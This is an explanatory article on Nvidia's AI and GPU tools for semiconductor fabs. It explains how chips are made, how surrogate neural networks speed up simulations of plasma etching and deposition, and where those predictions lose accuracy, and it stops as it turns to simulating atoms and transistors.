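# Nvidia's AI tools for chip production

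## What Nvidia announced, and how a chip is made

In November 2026 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, presented the "AI-defined fab". A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that each carry many chips. Nvidia uses the term "AI-defined" for a fab that relies on AI and accelerated computing at every stage of its engineering and operation, but still has people working in it. Accelerated computing means moving heavy calculations from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and have become the main hardware for AI. Nvidia designs GPUs but has no fabs. Other firms, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, make its chips, so its announcement covers software and computing hardware for other companies' factories.

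### From June to November 2026

The Russian technology site 3DNews reported the presentation on 4 November and linked to a post on Nvidia's own blog, published that day or earlier. Two weeks later, *Nvidia outlines AI-defined model for chip fabrication* (Sugue, 2026) described Nvidia's model as combining four things. Accelerated computing shortens simulations. Physics-based AI predicts how a material or process will behave without a full simulation each time. AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, take over sequences of engineering work. Digital twins, computer models of a machine or a whole factory, let engineers try out a change before they make it. Nvidia wants chipmakers to join these in a loop in which data from the production line feed the simulations and AI models, and engineers use those to compare alternatives and decide what to change on the factory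 floor. The reason for doing so is that assessing a process change can take days and experiments on a working production line are expensive.

Little of this was new in November. On 1 June, at its GTC conference in Taipei, Nvidia (2026) had announced that TSMC was using its GPUs and software for lithography, simulation, process control, inspection and scheduling, with gains that varied widely by stage. Nvidia was more cautious about digital twins, saying that TSMC was "exploring" its Omniverse software to build FabTwin, a virtual fab for comparing machine layouts.

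The phrase "AI-Defined Fabs" was in use by October at the latest, when it appeared in the headline of Nvidia's news from SEMICON West, a chip-industry fair in San Francisco. The news came from a keynote titled "The Next Generation of Chips Starts With AI" by Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's industrial and computational engineering business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Embeds CUDA-X Into Chip Fab Tools, Adding 2-3x Speedups* (2026) dates the press release to 14 October and lists six suppliers that had adopted Nvidia's libraries: Applied Materials and Lam Research, which build machines for depositing and etching; KLA, which builds inspection machines; and Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell design software. Nvidia also introduced a new library, cuPotential, which AI agents use to simulate how atoms and molecules interact. Siemens shared the stage that day. According to 이 (2026), in *엔비디아·지멘스,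 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*, a report for South Korea's *Electronic Times*, the two companies announced that they had built Nvidia's lithography library into Calibre, the Siemens program for checking chip layouts.

Nvidia's web page for the industry, *Accelerating Semiconductor Design and Manufacturing*, compares two ways of predicting what happens inside an etch or deposition reactor, the closed chamber in which a machine removes material from a wafer or adds it. A full simulation of the chamber takes days, while a neural network trained on such simulations gives an estimate in milliseconds. Sugue's account includes the same comparison for plasma, attributing the claim to Nvidia and the demonstration to Lam Research. Nvidia presents the speed-up as a help in designing chambers and developing processes. It does not shorten the time a wafer spends in the etching chamber.

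### From a design to a finished chip

Engineers start designing a chip by describing what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock, in a language similar to a programming language. This is called a register-transfer level (RTL) description. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then converts the description into a network of logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them and checks that signals arrive on time. Once the layout passes these checks, the team signs it off. Fixing a mistake found after sign-off can require a new set of masks and another manufacturing run.

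The layout is a stack of drawings, one for each layer that the fab will pattern. A mask maker writes each drawing onto a photomask, a plate the fab uses to print the pattern on the wafer with light. An exact copy of the drawing would print with rounded corners and shortened line ends, because light spreads and interferes at these dimensions. Computational lithography calculates mask shapes that will print the intended pattern despite this distortion. It requires more computation with the newest printing machines and with masks that use curves instead of straight edges. One source puts the work at trillions of physical calculations and describes the time they take as an obstacle to mass production.

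Then the wafer, 30 centimetres across in a modern fab, goes through a cycle that repeats many times. A machine deposits a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal, often by letting gases react on the wafer's surface. For lithography, another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called the resist. A scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and a liquid developer dissolves the parts that the light has altered. Etching then removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Most etching machines use a plasma, a gas in which an electric field has knocked electrons off some of the atoms. Charged particles from the plasma hit the wafer almost vertically and cut narrow trenches with steep walls. In some rounds, instead of etching, the fab implants atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts. The fab then cleans the wafer, and often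 polishes it, before adding the next film. The early rounds build the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and the later ones build the wiring above them.

Every step has a recipe, which is the machine's settings for gas, pressure, power, temperature and time. In its announcement with TSMC, Nvidia mentions thousands of steps and hundreds of thousands of process parameters that engineers can analyse.

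Between steps, the fab measures the thickness of films and the width of lines, and uses optical or electron-beam machines to look for particles, broken lines and holes that failed to open. The final measure of success is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Small losses at each step compound over a long process. If a process has 1,000 steps and each, independently of the others, leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips undamaged, the yield is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If each step leaves 99.99 per cent undamaged, the yield is about 90 per cent. Real defects are not independent and some steps are riskier than others, but the example shows why chipmakers will pay for small improvements in a single step.

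A second measure is cycle time, the time a wafer takes from entering the fab to completion. For an advanced chip, this is usually months. Wafers spend only part of that time being processed. They also wait for machines, because many products share them and each wafer must return to them repeatedly.

Once a wafer is finished, testers touch fine probes to each chip to find the ones that work, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. Packaging fixes a die to a base that connects it to the rest of the computer and, in an AI processor, joins it to other dies and to stacks of memory. A final test follows. Packaging is a separate industrial stage and sometimes takes place on another continent. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported in July that the dies for Nvidia's Blackwell processors made at the fab in Arizona still go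 to Taiwan for packaging.

### Developing a process and running it

The steps above describe a process that already works, but developing one for a new generation of chips takes years. Engineers choose the materials and the shape of the transistor, equipment makers design chambers, and process teams then search for a recipe for each step. The search is slow because the steps interact. A slightly thicker film needs a longer etch, the longer etch wears away more of the resist, and the resulting trench may be too wide for the metal that a later step puts in it. Traditionally, teams run test wafers, cut some of them open, measure them under an electron microscope and adjust the recipes.

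Simulation can replace part of this trial and error. Engineers use technology computer-aided design, or TCAD, to simulate how the fab will form a transistor and how the transistor will then behave. At smaller scales they simulate atoms, for instance to learn how a candidate material conducts, and at larger scales they simulate reactors and whole factories. Nvidia describes its work with Applied Materials in the same order, from simulations of materials, to physics-based models for developing chambers and recipes, to digital twins of the fab. Applied Materials says the twins are for planning equipment layout, finding bottlenecks and adjusting process control before anything changes in the real fab.

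Once a process goes into volume production, the aim becomes making every wafer the same, and engineers change recipes reluctantly, in small corrections. The most useful calculations at this stage detect drift in a machine, recognise defects or decide which wafers go to which machine next. They have to keep pace with the production line, and a wrong answer can ruin wafers. Mistakes matter less in process development, because engineers normally check a tool's suggestion on a test wafer before relying on it.

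Faster development can bring a new generation of chips to market earlier, or with a better yield at the start. It does not let an existing fab process more wafers per day, which depends on the machines and how fully the fab uses them.

### Three ways of saving time

The simplest way to save time is to solve the same equations on a GPU. A solver is a program that simulates a physical process by solving its equations numerically. It typically divides the modelled space into small cells and calculates the temperature, voltage or gas density in each. This produces a large system of linear equations, Ax = b, where x lists the unknown values. Nearly all the entries of the matrix A are zero because each cell depends directly only on its neighbours. The solver may have to solve such a system at every step of simulated time. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, so it can work on many parts of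 the system at once.

Nvidia provides software for this kind of calculation in CUDA-X, its collection of libraries for computing on its GPUs. One of them, cuDSS, solves sparse systems like the one above. Sugue reports that COMSOL, which sells simulation software, calls cuDSS from its own program. Applied Materials has built it into Ginestra, its platform for simulating materials and devices. Engineers can therefore keep using the software they know while the calculations run on GPUs. They can also trust the results as much as before, within the usual limits of numerical precision, because the physics in the program has not changed. Each adoption also creates demand for Nvidia's GPUs, so the company has a commercial interest in the speed comparisons it makes with CPUs.

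A surrogate model is a neural network that engineers train on a solver's results to predict the solver's output. It is much faster than the solver because it performs a fixed series of multiplications instead of working its way to a solution. PhysicsNeMo is Nvidia's framework for building such models. Nvidia's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* gives the example of SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker whose engineers trained surrogates for etching simulations. Engineers must first run the solver enough times to produce training examples. The surrogate also adds a new source of error, and they have good reason to trust it only for cases that resemble those examples.

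Samsung is trying to extend that range for simulations of heat and mechanical stress across a chip. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Showcases AI-Driven Semiconductor Engineering Research and Collaboration with NVIDIA* (November 2026) reports that Samsung's team divides a large structure into smaller regions and uses an AI model to predict the response of each. The method passes information across the boundaries between regions until the predictions form one consistent solution. This allows a model trained on small pieces to be used for a structure too large to simulate whole in fine detail.

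AI can also choose or carry out the next step of the work, which mostly saves people's time. An engineer improving a chamber has to set up a simulation, wait, read the result, decide what to try next and begin again. In July 2026, as IT-Online reported, Nvidia added PhysicsNeMo and CUDA-X to its Agent Toolkit, software for building AI agents, so that an agent could use both. Nvidia described the procedure at the event in Seoul where Samsung showed its research. The agent translates a design goal into a geometry, materials and boundary conditions, runs a surrogate or a full solver as needed, evaluates the result and picks the next candidate. The agent doesn't calculate the physics itself, so its conclusions can be no better than the models it uses. But if it chooses candidates well, it can reach a good design with fewer simulations, which adds to the time saved by running each one faster.

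Agents have spread furthest in software for chip design. Suppliers of industrial software introduced agent products at Nvidia's conference in San Jose, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and software giants bring industrial manufacturing into the AI era*. Nvidia names Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys as the firms building agents for chip design and verification. In more modest uses, Advantest, a maker of chip testers, has agents that select which AI model to apply to each task, and TSMC uses image-recognition models to sort defects into classes. Sugue notes that engineers still make the decisions in chip production.

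The table sets out which tools belong to which stage.

| Stage | What the computer works out | Nvidia tool | Kind of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of materials | Behaviour of electrons, atoms and molecules | cuEST, cuPotential | Same equations on GPUs; agents run some of the simulations |
| Transistor and process simulation (TCAD) | Shape and electrical behaviour of a transistor | cuDSS, cuISS, PhysicsNeMo | Same equations on GPUs; surrogate |
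| Development of etching and deposition | Conditions inside the reactor | PhysicsNeMo | Surrogate |
| Chip design and checking | Layout, timing and correctness of the circuit | CUDA-X libraries and agents within EDA software | Same equations on GPUs; AI takes the next step |
| Mask preparation | Mask shapes that print correctly | cuLitho | Same equations on GPUs |
| Process control | Patterns in measurements from the machines | cuML | Same calculation on GPUs |
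| Inspection | Presence and type of defects | Metropolis, TAO Toolkit | AI takes the next step |
| Scheduling | Which wafers go to which machine, and when | CUDA programs on H200 GPUs | Same calculation on GPUs |
| Factory planning | Flow of material through a layout | Omniverse | Trial on a digital twin |
| Test | Which AI model suits a task | NeMo Switchyard | AI takes the next step |

Factory planning fits the scheme badly. A digital twin may run on GPUs and may contain surrogates, but its main benefit is letting planners find a bad layout before any machines are installed. Process control and scheduling fit only loosely with the GPU solvers, because their programs analyse data or search for a good plan and do not solve physics equations. Implantation has no row because none of these tools is specific to it; engineers simulate it as part of TCAD.

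## Predicting etching and deposition in milliseconds

Nvidia's claim of milliseconds is for a single prediction by a trained surrogate model. The overall time saved depends on how many solver runs are still needed to train the model and check its most promising results. Those runs are slow because many processes happen at once in an etching chamber.

### What a solver has to calculate

To etch silicon dioxide, a machine feeds gases containing carbon and fluorine into a low-pressure chamber and applies a voltage that reverses millions of times a second. Free electrons gain energy from the changing electric field and collide with gas molecules. Some collisions knock out more electrons and leave ions behind, while others break the molecules into reactive fragments. A thin layer with few electrons, the sheath, forms above the wafer, and the strong field across it accelerates ions onto the surface.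 Fluorine combines with silicon at the surface to form a gas that the pump removes, and the impact of the ions speeds up the reaction. Carbon-rich fragments settle on the side walls of the etched trench as a protective film similar to Teflon, so the trench gets deeper without getting much wider. Deposition can take place in a similar chamber.

All these effects depend on one another. At higher pressure the electrons collide more often and lose energy, which changes the mix of fragments. The densities of electrons and ions determine the electric field, which affects where the particles go. Material from the wafer enters the plasma and changes its composition. The plasma also heats the wafer, which changes the speed of the reactions on it. A solver therefore has to calculate gas flow, heat, plasma, electromagnetic fields and surface chemistry together, or alternate between them until the results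 agree.

Even a much simplified case takes hours. Zou, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Plasma I*, a study from a Huawei laboratory in Hong Kong and several universities, simulated a standard research chamber filled only with argon, which avoids the chemistry of etching. For both electrons and ions, their solver applies a balance equation:

∂n/∂t + ∇·Γ = S

Here n is the number of particles per unit volume, Γ is their flow and S is the net rate at which collisions create them. The number of particles in a small region can change only through flow across its boundary or creation inside it. Another equation tracks the energy of the electrons. Poisson's equation then gives the electric potential φ from the difference between the ion density nᵢ and the electron density nₑ, with ε₀ and e as physical constants:

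−ε₀∇²φ = e(nᵢ − nₑ)

The solver advances these equations in small time steps until the plasma repeats from one voltage cycle to the next, which takes at least 300 cycles. At 13.56 megahertz, a common frequency for such machines, 300 cycles last 22 millionths of a second. Zou and colleagues used the chamber's symmetry to simulate only a two-dimensional slice of 4,624 cells, but each run still took an average of 3.8 hours on one processor core. Real etching gases involve many more kinds of particles and reactions, and a chamber without that symmetry needs a three-dimensional grid.

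Another problem is that no practical grid can cover both a chamber tens of centimetres across and a trench that may be tens of nanometres wide, roughly ten million times smaller. Engineers usually simulate the reactor first and pass the resulting streams of particles to a feature-scale solver, which calculates the shape of a single trench or hole. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes one used at Lam Research. The solver stores the distance from each point in a small volume to the surface and moves the surface at a speed that varies from place to place. Most of the computing goes into finding that speed, because the walls of a deep hole shield its bottom from some particles while others reach the bottom by bouncing off the walls. A run took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, but the team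 had chosen a coarse grid to save time.

This difference between reactor and feature may explain why Nvidia's figures vary. In a December 2025 post about TCAD, which includes feature-scale etching, Nvidia described cutting simulation times "from hours to milliseconds". Its semiconductor industry page refers to "multi-day" simulations of etch and deposition reactors. Nvidia does not specify the solver, grid or computer behind either figure.

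### Training a surrogate

Engineers first decide which recipe settings to vary, and over what range. Zou and colleagues varied three: voltage from 100 to 200 volts, pressure from 0.5 to 2 torr and frequency from 6.78 to 54.24 megahertz. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible as settings are added, since ten values for each of three settings make 1,000 recipes and ten for each of eleven make 100 billion. The team instead used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into as many intervals as there are runs and uses each interval once, so even a small number of runs covers the full range of every setting.

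They ran the solver for 1,000 recipes in the two-dimensional chamber and kept 200 of the results out of training for testing. Half of the test recipes were well inside the range and half were close to its edge.

The network also needs the geometry in numerical form, such as a grid or a graph. Each cell of a grid holds values such as density and temperature, much as a pixel holds a colour, so the network can use methods from image processing. A graph consists of points and links between neighbouring points, and it can follow irregular shapes and have more points where there is fine detail. *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration* (2026) uses the irregular mesh of a transistor simulation directly as the graph, so the surrogate makes a prediction at every point of the mesh.

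Training then consists of adjusting the network's weights, θ, to bring its predictions closer to the solver's results. For the 2D chamber, most of the networks that Zou and colleagues tested minimise the mean squared difference:

L(θ) = (1 / 4BM) Σ [ẑ(b, k, x; θ) − z(b, k, x)]²

The sum runs over B recipes (b), M cells (x) and four physical quantities (k): electron density, ion density, electric potential and electron temperature. The solver's value is z and the network's prediction is ẑ, both rescaled so that large numbers such as densities do not outweigh small ones. An optimisation program repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect L, then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces it. Engineers can also add a penalty for predictions that violate a known physical law, as the transistor study does for the conservation of current.

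Once trained, the network predicts the result for a new recipe in a single pass. It multiplies the settings by its weights, applies a simple function and repeats these steps through a fixed number of layers. The solver has to work through hundreds of voltage cycles to find the state in which the plasma's behavior repeats, but the network predicts that state directly because its training examples paired settings only with that final state.

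PhysicsNeMo includes several types of network for this work and the code to train them on many GPUs. Nvidia advises engineers to start with one of its worked examples and replace the data. For a surrogate of fluid flow, for instance, they would start with a network that predicts the eddies behind an obstacle. In November 2025 Nvidia added Apollo, a family of models it has already trained for particular fields of science and engineering. With either tool, engineers still need solver runs for their own chambers and materials, which require the most computing.

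### How many solver runs a surrogate needs

Zou and colleagues trained five types of network on between 25 and 800 simulation runs and recorded how many runs each type needed to bring its average error down to 1 per cent. The error for each quantity is the size of the difference between the predicted and simulated fields, divided by the size of the simulated field. The table gives their results for the two-dimensional chamber, with the solver time in core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour).

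| Type of network | Runs for 1% error, middle of the range | Solver time | Runs for 1% error, near the edge | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 100 | 380 core-hours | 800 | 3,042 core-hours |
| U-Net | 100 | 380 core-hours | 600 | 2,281 core-hours |
| Transolver | 200 | 760 core-hours | 400 | 1,521 core-hours |
| PCA-Net | 600 | 2,281 core-hours | Not reached with 800 | – |
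| Coordinate network | Not reached with 800 | – | Not reached with 800 | – |

The three networks that need fewer runs all let distant parts of the chamber influence one another. A Fourier neural operator breaks a field down into waves, adjusts them and adds them back together. A U-Net applies small filters to the grid at several levels of detail, and Transolver groups points that behave alike and exchanges information between the groups. The coordinate network predicts each point separately, and even with 800 runs its average error in the middle of the range was 2 per cent.

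PCA-Net builds each field from up to 96 fixed patterns and predicts only how much of each to use. The patterns could reproduce the test fields well, but the network's predictions were about 10 to 13 times less accurate than the patterns allowed. The difficulty was in learning how the plasma responds to a change of recipe, which requires training on more solver runs.

A low average error can also mask larger errors in parts of the chamber. With only 25 training runs, the Fourier neural operator's error in electron density was about 4 per cent in the main body of the plasma and 7 per cent in the outer part of the chamber, where the U-Net's error was 15 per cent. Etching has to be uniform from the centre of the wafer to its rim, so engineers may need to judge a surrogate by its error in the worst region. Zou and colleagues suggest weighting the sheath that faces the wafer more heavily, and they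 describe their 1 per cent target as a convenient basis for comparison, not a manufacturing standard.

### SK hynix's model of a moving surface

Unlike the argon chamber, a trench changes shape during the simulation, so SK hynix needed a surrogate that could track this change. According to Nvidia, SK hynix's engineers had reservations about neural operators because these often require large datasets. They chose a graph network simulator, which learns how each small piece of the surface moves in response to its surroundings. A single etching simulation supplies many examples of this local movement because it contains many pieces at many moments.

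On small datasets, Zou and colleagues got their best results with a neural operator, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they used smooth fields and a fixed grid, which favour a wave-based method, and they did not test a graph network simulator.

In a simulator of this kind, the points of the mesh become the nodes of a graph. Each node i carries a list of numbers, hᵢ, which might describe its material and recent movement. The network then carries out several rounds of message passing. In each round, it computes a message mᵢⱼ for every pair of linked nodes from their lists and the distance dᵢⱼ between them. It then updates each node using the sum of the messages that arrive there:

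mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ, dᵢⱼ)

hᵢ ← g(hᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

Both f and g are small neural networks, and the simulator uses the same two at every point. After one round, a node's list reflects its immediate neighbours. After ten rounds, it reflects points up to ten links away. A final small network converts the list into a velocity vᵢ, and the program moves the point:

xᵢ(t + Δt) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢΔt

The program feeds the new shape back into the network and repeats the procedure until the etch is complete. A full prediction needs one pass through the network for every time step, so it takes more computation than a surrogate that predicts only the final state.

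Existing simulators of this type did not reproduce etching well enough for SK hynix, and Nvidia lists six changes that its engineers made. MeshGraphNet, a design that passes messages along the links of a mesh, reduced the memory that the model needed. Multi-scale message passing lowered the loss during training. It adds links between points that are further apart, so information can travel from the top of a deep trench to the bottom in fewer rounds. The Chamfer loss, which the engineers used in calculating velocities, also lowered the training loss. It measures the distance between two sets of points, A and B, without matching them up in advance. In its usual form, it is:

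C(A, B) = mean over a in A of the squared distance to the nearest b + mean over b in B of the squared distance to the nearest a

This suits etching because the surface stretches as it moves, and a point in the prediction may have no exact counterpart in the solver's result.

The remaining changes made the finished model's predictions more accurate. One was to rebuild the mesh at every step, since points that move with the surface bunch up in some places and leave gaps in others. Another was to update the material at each point, which matters when the etch breaks through one layer into another that wears away at a different speed. A third was to select which properties to give the network as input. Nvidia doesn't say how large any of these improvements were. A lower training loss is weaker evidence than better predictions, because it shows only that the network fits its training examples more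 closely.

The model's speed is also uncertain. A reduction from hours to milliseconds would be a speedup of at least several thousand times. Yet *삼성·SK하닉, 엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 가속* (손, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper *Etoday*, says SK hynix predicts etched shapes only tens of times faster. Perhaps the larger figure describes one pass through a network and the smaller one a complete etch with all its steps and re-meshing, but neither source explains the gap. *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026), from the same month, gives a figure for a different calculation. It reports that SK hynix analyzed heat and deformation across a whole chip more than 30 times faster by dividing the work among GPUs than with a CPU running 32 threads.

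박 also reports why SK hynix wants a surrogate for etching. An SK hynix team leader told the audience in Seoul that an etch in practice has five or more steps, so the number of cases multiplies. Ten candidate recipes for each of five steps would give 100,000 sequences. Experimental data are scarce, and each year's products bring new equipment and materials, so models go out of date much faster than in other industries. SK hynix's approach is to train a surrogate on little data and use it to generate more. It also plans to have AI help write the models, which would make outdated ones quicker to replace.

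In *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) published error figures for etched shapes from another kind of network, which treats etching as a video. They simulated a ten-minute etch of silicon dioxide under 918 recipes and saved a picture of the trench's cross-section every 30 seconds of the simulated etch. The solver took about 1,300 seconds per recipe, or two weeks in total. They trained the network on 734 recipes and tested it on the other 184. The network predicts the next ten pictures from the first ten and the recipe, taking 39 milliseconds per picture.

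Its average error in depth was 32 nanometres, which Lu and colleagues report as 1.6 per cent. They appear to have divided by the height of the whole picture, since the error was 8.28 of 512 pixels. At their average etching speed of 1.2 nanometres per second, the trench is only about 720 nanometres deep after ten minutes, so the error is more than 4 per cent of its depth. The error in the width of the trench's bottom was 29 nanometres. Errors of this size may be acceptable for comparing recipes for wide trenches, but some features of an advanced chip are narrower than that.

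The comparison of 39 milliseconds with 1,300 seconds also omits the time needed to produce the first ten pictures. For a new recipe, engineers must still run the solver for the first half of the etch to get them. If the solver takes equally long to simulate each minute of etching, the complete prediction is only about twice as fast as a full simulation.

### Two speed-ups at Applied Materials

Applied Materials has made its solver faster and trained a surrogate on the solver's results. Both are part of ACE+, its software for simulating chambers and processes. Nvidia's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* explains that ACE+ combines models of fluid flow, heat, plasma, surface reactions and electromagnetic effects to show how a chamber's design and settings interact. Its topography simulations, which calculate the shape of the surface, run up to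 35 times faster on GPUs. Applied Materials says studies that used to take a week now finish the same day.

The 35-fold gain comes from running the solver on faster hardware. Engineers then use PhysicsNeMo to train a surrogate on the data from ACE+, so that they can change a setting and see the predicted effect almost at once. Both companies call this a real-time digital twin. The AI-generated summary above Nvidia's post makes it seem that the 35-fold gain comes from PhysicsNeMo. Neither company says how fast the surrogate is or how closely it matches the solver.

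A faster solver makes a surrogate quicker to train, but also less necessary. If a simulation takes two hours instead of three days, engineers who want to compare twenty recipes may simulate each one directly.

### What it costs to screen 10,000 recipes

For example, if a solver run takes 3 days (259,200 seconds) on one machine and a query to the surrogate takes 10 milliseconds, the query is about 26 million times faster.

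Screening 10,000 recipes with the solver alone takes 30,000 machine-days. With a surrogate, engineers run the solver for 300 training recipes, train the network and query it for all 10,000, which takes 100 seconds. They then run the solver for the 20 most promising recipes to confirm the predictions. The 320 solver runs take 960 machine-days, which reduces machine time by a factor of about 31, not counting the time to train the network, which is normally small by comparison.

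In general, if N is the number of recipes to screen, T the number of training runs and C the number of confirming runs, the saving is close to a factor of N / (T + C). This formula omits query time. Nvidia says in *One Giant Leap for AI Physics*, its announcement of Apollo, that surrogates can predict new cases in seconds. At five seconds per query, the 10,000 queries would take 14 hours on one machine, and the saving would still be a factor of about 31.

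The number of recipes matters far more. The surrogate cuts the work by a factor of three when engineers screen 1,000 recipes, but it takes more work than it saves when they screen fewer than 320, unless they can reuse it. A second search within the same range would need only the confirming runs, so the short life of SK hynix's models is a big disadvantage.

Engineers would usually run many simulations at once, so the saving in calendar time is slightly different. With 100 machines, the 10,000 runs take 300 days. The 300 training runs take nine days and the confirming runs another three, so the search takes 12 days, a 25-fold saving.

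The gains from a faster solver and a surrogate multiply. If the solver in this example ran 35 times faster, each run would take about two hours and the 320 runs would take 27 machine-days. That is about 1,100 times less than the original 30,000, with a factor of 31 from the surrogate and 35 from the hardware.

Few companies would have used 30,000 machine-days on one search, however. Without a surrogate, engineers would have simulated perhaps a few hundred recipes and chosen the best. Much of the benefit is therefore that engineers can search more recipes with about the same amount of computing. Nvidia likewise describes SK hynix's aim as evaluating tens of thousands of cases.

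The assumption of 300 training runs may also be optimistic. Zou and colleagues needed between 100 and 800 for 1 per cent accuracy with three settings and one inert gas, and their best three networks needed at least 400 near the edge of the range. Lu and colleagues used 734 for a single combination of material and gases. A production recipe can have a dozen settings, and every training run beyond 300 reduces the saving.

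### Where the predictions go wrong

A surrogate gives an answer for any recipe, even one far from all its training examples, whereas a solver often fails visibly when its equations have no stable solution. A surrogate's errors can grow even within the training range. In the argon study, the U-Net trained on all 800 runs had an average error of 0.13 per cent in the middle of the range and 0.70 per cent near the edge. Good recipes often lie near the edge of a range, because engineers push power or pressure as far as the machine allows.

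Changing the material or gas is more drastic. Lu and colleagues trained only on silicon dioxide with one gas mixture, and say they have not validated the model for silicon, silicon nitride or chlorine chemistry. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of the surrogate's prediction for each recipe, for example by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Where these differ, engineers run the solver and add the result to the training set. The transistor study mentioned above uses such a loop. This saves solver runs, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

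Surrogates that move in time steps can also accumulate errors, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If a network makes a trench slightly too wide, more ions reach the bottom in the next step, and the predicted trench widens further. An error that grows by 2 per cent per step is about seven times as large after 100 steps. When Lu and colleagues gave their network one initial picture from the solver instead of ten, the average error in the angle of the side walls rose from 1.4 to 3.0 degrees, and accuracy declined over longer predictions. The error in depth fell slightly. In a process with five etching steps, errors from each etching step also carry over into the starting shape for the next.

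A surrogate also reproduces errors in the solver itself. The argon solver, for instance, keeps the gas at a constant temperature and treats electrons and ions as fluids, so a network that matches it to within 1 per cent may be much further from a real plasma. Physicists use similar surrogates for the hot exhaust gas in fusion reactors. *Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations* (2026) concludes that the network is probably much closer to the simulations than the simulations are to reality. It adds that the average error does not limit how wrong a single prediction can be.

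Lu and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons with real wafers. They gave their network the first five electron-microscope pictures from each of two real etches, and it predicted the rest without further training. On simulated etches with five initial pictures, the error was about 7 pixels in depth and 1.8 degrees in wall angle. On the two real etches, the depth was off by 21 and 13 pixels and the angle by 9 and 6 degrees. The network still followed the general progress of the etch, but two recipes are too few to show how it would perform across a wide range of them. Companies can reduce the gap by adjusting the solver or the surrogate to measurements from their own machines, but this requires some of the test wafers that simulation should help them save.

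### Finding a recipe with fewer wafers

Some surrogates use wafer measurements as input, which makes good use of the few that engineers have. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (Yanguas-Gil and Elam, 2025) describes one built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Atomic layer deposition exposes a surface to two reactants in turn. Each reacts until it has used up the available sites, so every cycle adds the same very thin layer, even deep inside a hole. In the plasma version, one of the reactants consists of short-lived fragments such as single oxygen atoms. Many of these combine into inactive molecules when they hit the walls of a hole, so they never reach the bottom. Depending on how often this happens, a complete coating takes from three to more than a thousand times as long as the first short test.

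Engineers would normally find the right exposure by trial and error. The Argonne surrogate needs two deliberately short exposures, the second twice as long as the first. Engineers cut the samples open and measure the film's thickness at several depths. From these values, the network calculates the factor by which to lengthen the exposure. Yanguas-Gil and Elam trained it on 20,000 simulated processes in a hole 50 times as deep as it is wide, and tested it on 5,000 others. With two samples, the average error was well below 5 per cent and most predictions were within 10 per cent of the correct time. With one sample, the network overestimated the time by an average of 25 per cent, and individual errors were often far larger. Engineers cannot tell from a single profile whether the film is thin at the bottom because the reaction is slow or because the fragments are disappearing on the way. Seven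 measurements per sample were enough. However, all the samples were simulated, and real measurements contain noise.

Training on thousands of simulations was possible here because the process involves only a few reactions. For plasma etching, Lam Research had already studied what happens when an algorithm has no simulations to learn from and every data point costs money. In 2023, Kanarik and colleagues set up a competition between engineers and algorithms to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings, and the result had to meet targets for six properties, such as etching speed and width. The players tested their recipes on Lam's feature-scale solver instead of a real machine, and they could not see how the solver worked. Each recipe cost them $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, which was roughly the real price. A recipe chosen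 at random had a 0.003 per cent chance of success.

Six engineers with doctorates and three people with no relevant experience took part. The engineers usually changed one or two settings at a time. They made quick progress at first, then struggled to meet all the targets at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the goal for $105,000.

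The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next recipe by weighing a good predicted outcome against the value of exploring unfamiliar settings. The statistical model is also a surrogate, but it starts with no knowledge of plasma and learns only from the recipes already tested. Three such algorithms made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. The researchers let one attempt continue beyond the engineer's budget, and it needed $739,000.

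The results changed when the best engineer did the early work. Kanarik and colleagues gave the algorithms the engineer's data at five different stages, along with a narrower range of settings to search. With the earliest handover, the algorithms still lost more often than they won. With the handover at the third stage, the best algorithm finished the job for a median total of $52,000, including the engineer's share. Later handovers cost more because the engineer spent money on fine adjustments that the algorithm made more efficiently.

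The researchers halved costs in a single simulated process, but the saving depends on handing over at the right moment, which they could identify only afterwards. They had adjusted the solver until it reproduced the general behaviour of real etches. In a 2024 talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, co-author Richard Gottscho called the virtual environment "not precisely predictive". Kanarik and colleagues also expected resistance in the laboratory, because the algorithms change many settings at once without explanation.

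Lam began to build the lessons into its development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). By November 2025, Nvidia reported, Lam was also working with Nvidia on surrogates for plasma reactors, and a year later Lam was behind the demonstration of plasma predictions in milliseconds. The algorithms lost because they knew nothing about plasma at the start. Kanarik and colleagues name physics models as one possible way to supply that knowledge, so a surrogate of the reactor might let the computer take over earlier. Engineers would still need test wafers, because the researchers think the way settings interact close to the target will always require new data.

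## Simulating atoms and transistors

A simulation of etching or deposition predicts the shape of a layer. How well the layer insulates or conducts depends on the arrangement of its atoms, and some layers in the newest transistors are only a few atoms thick.

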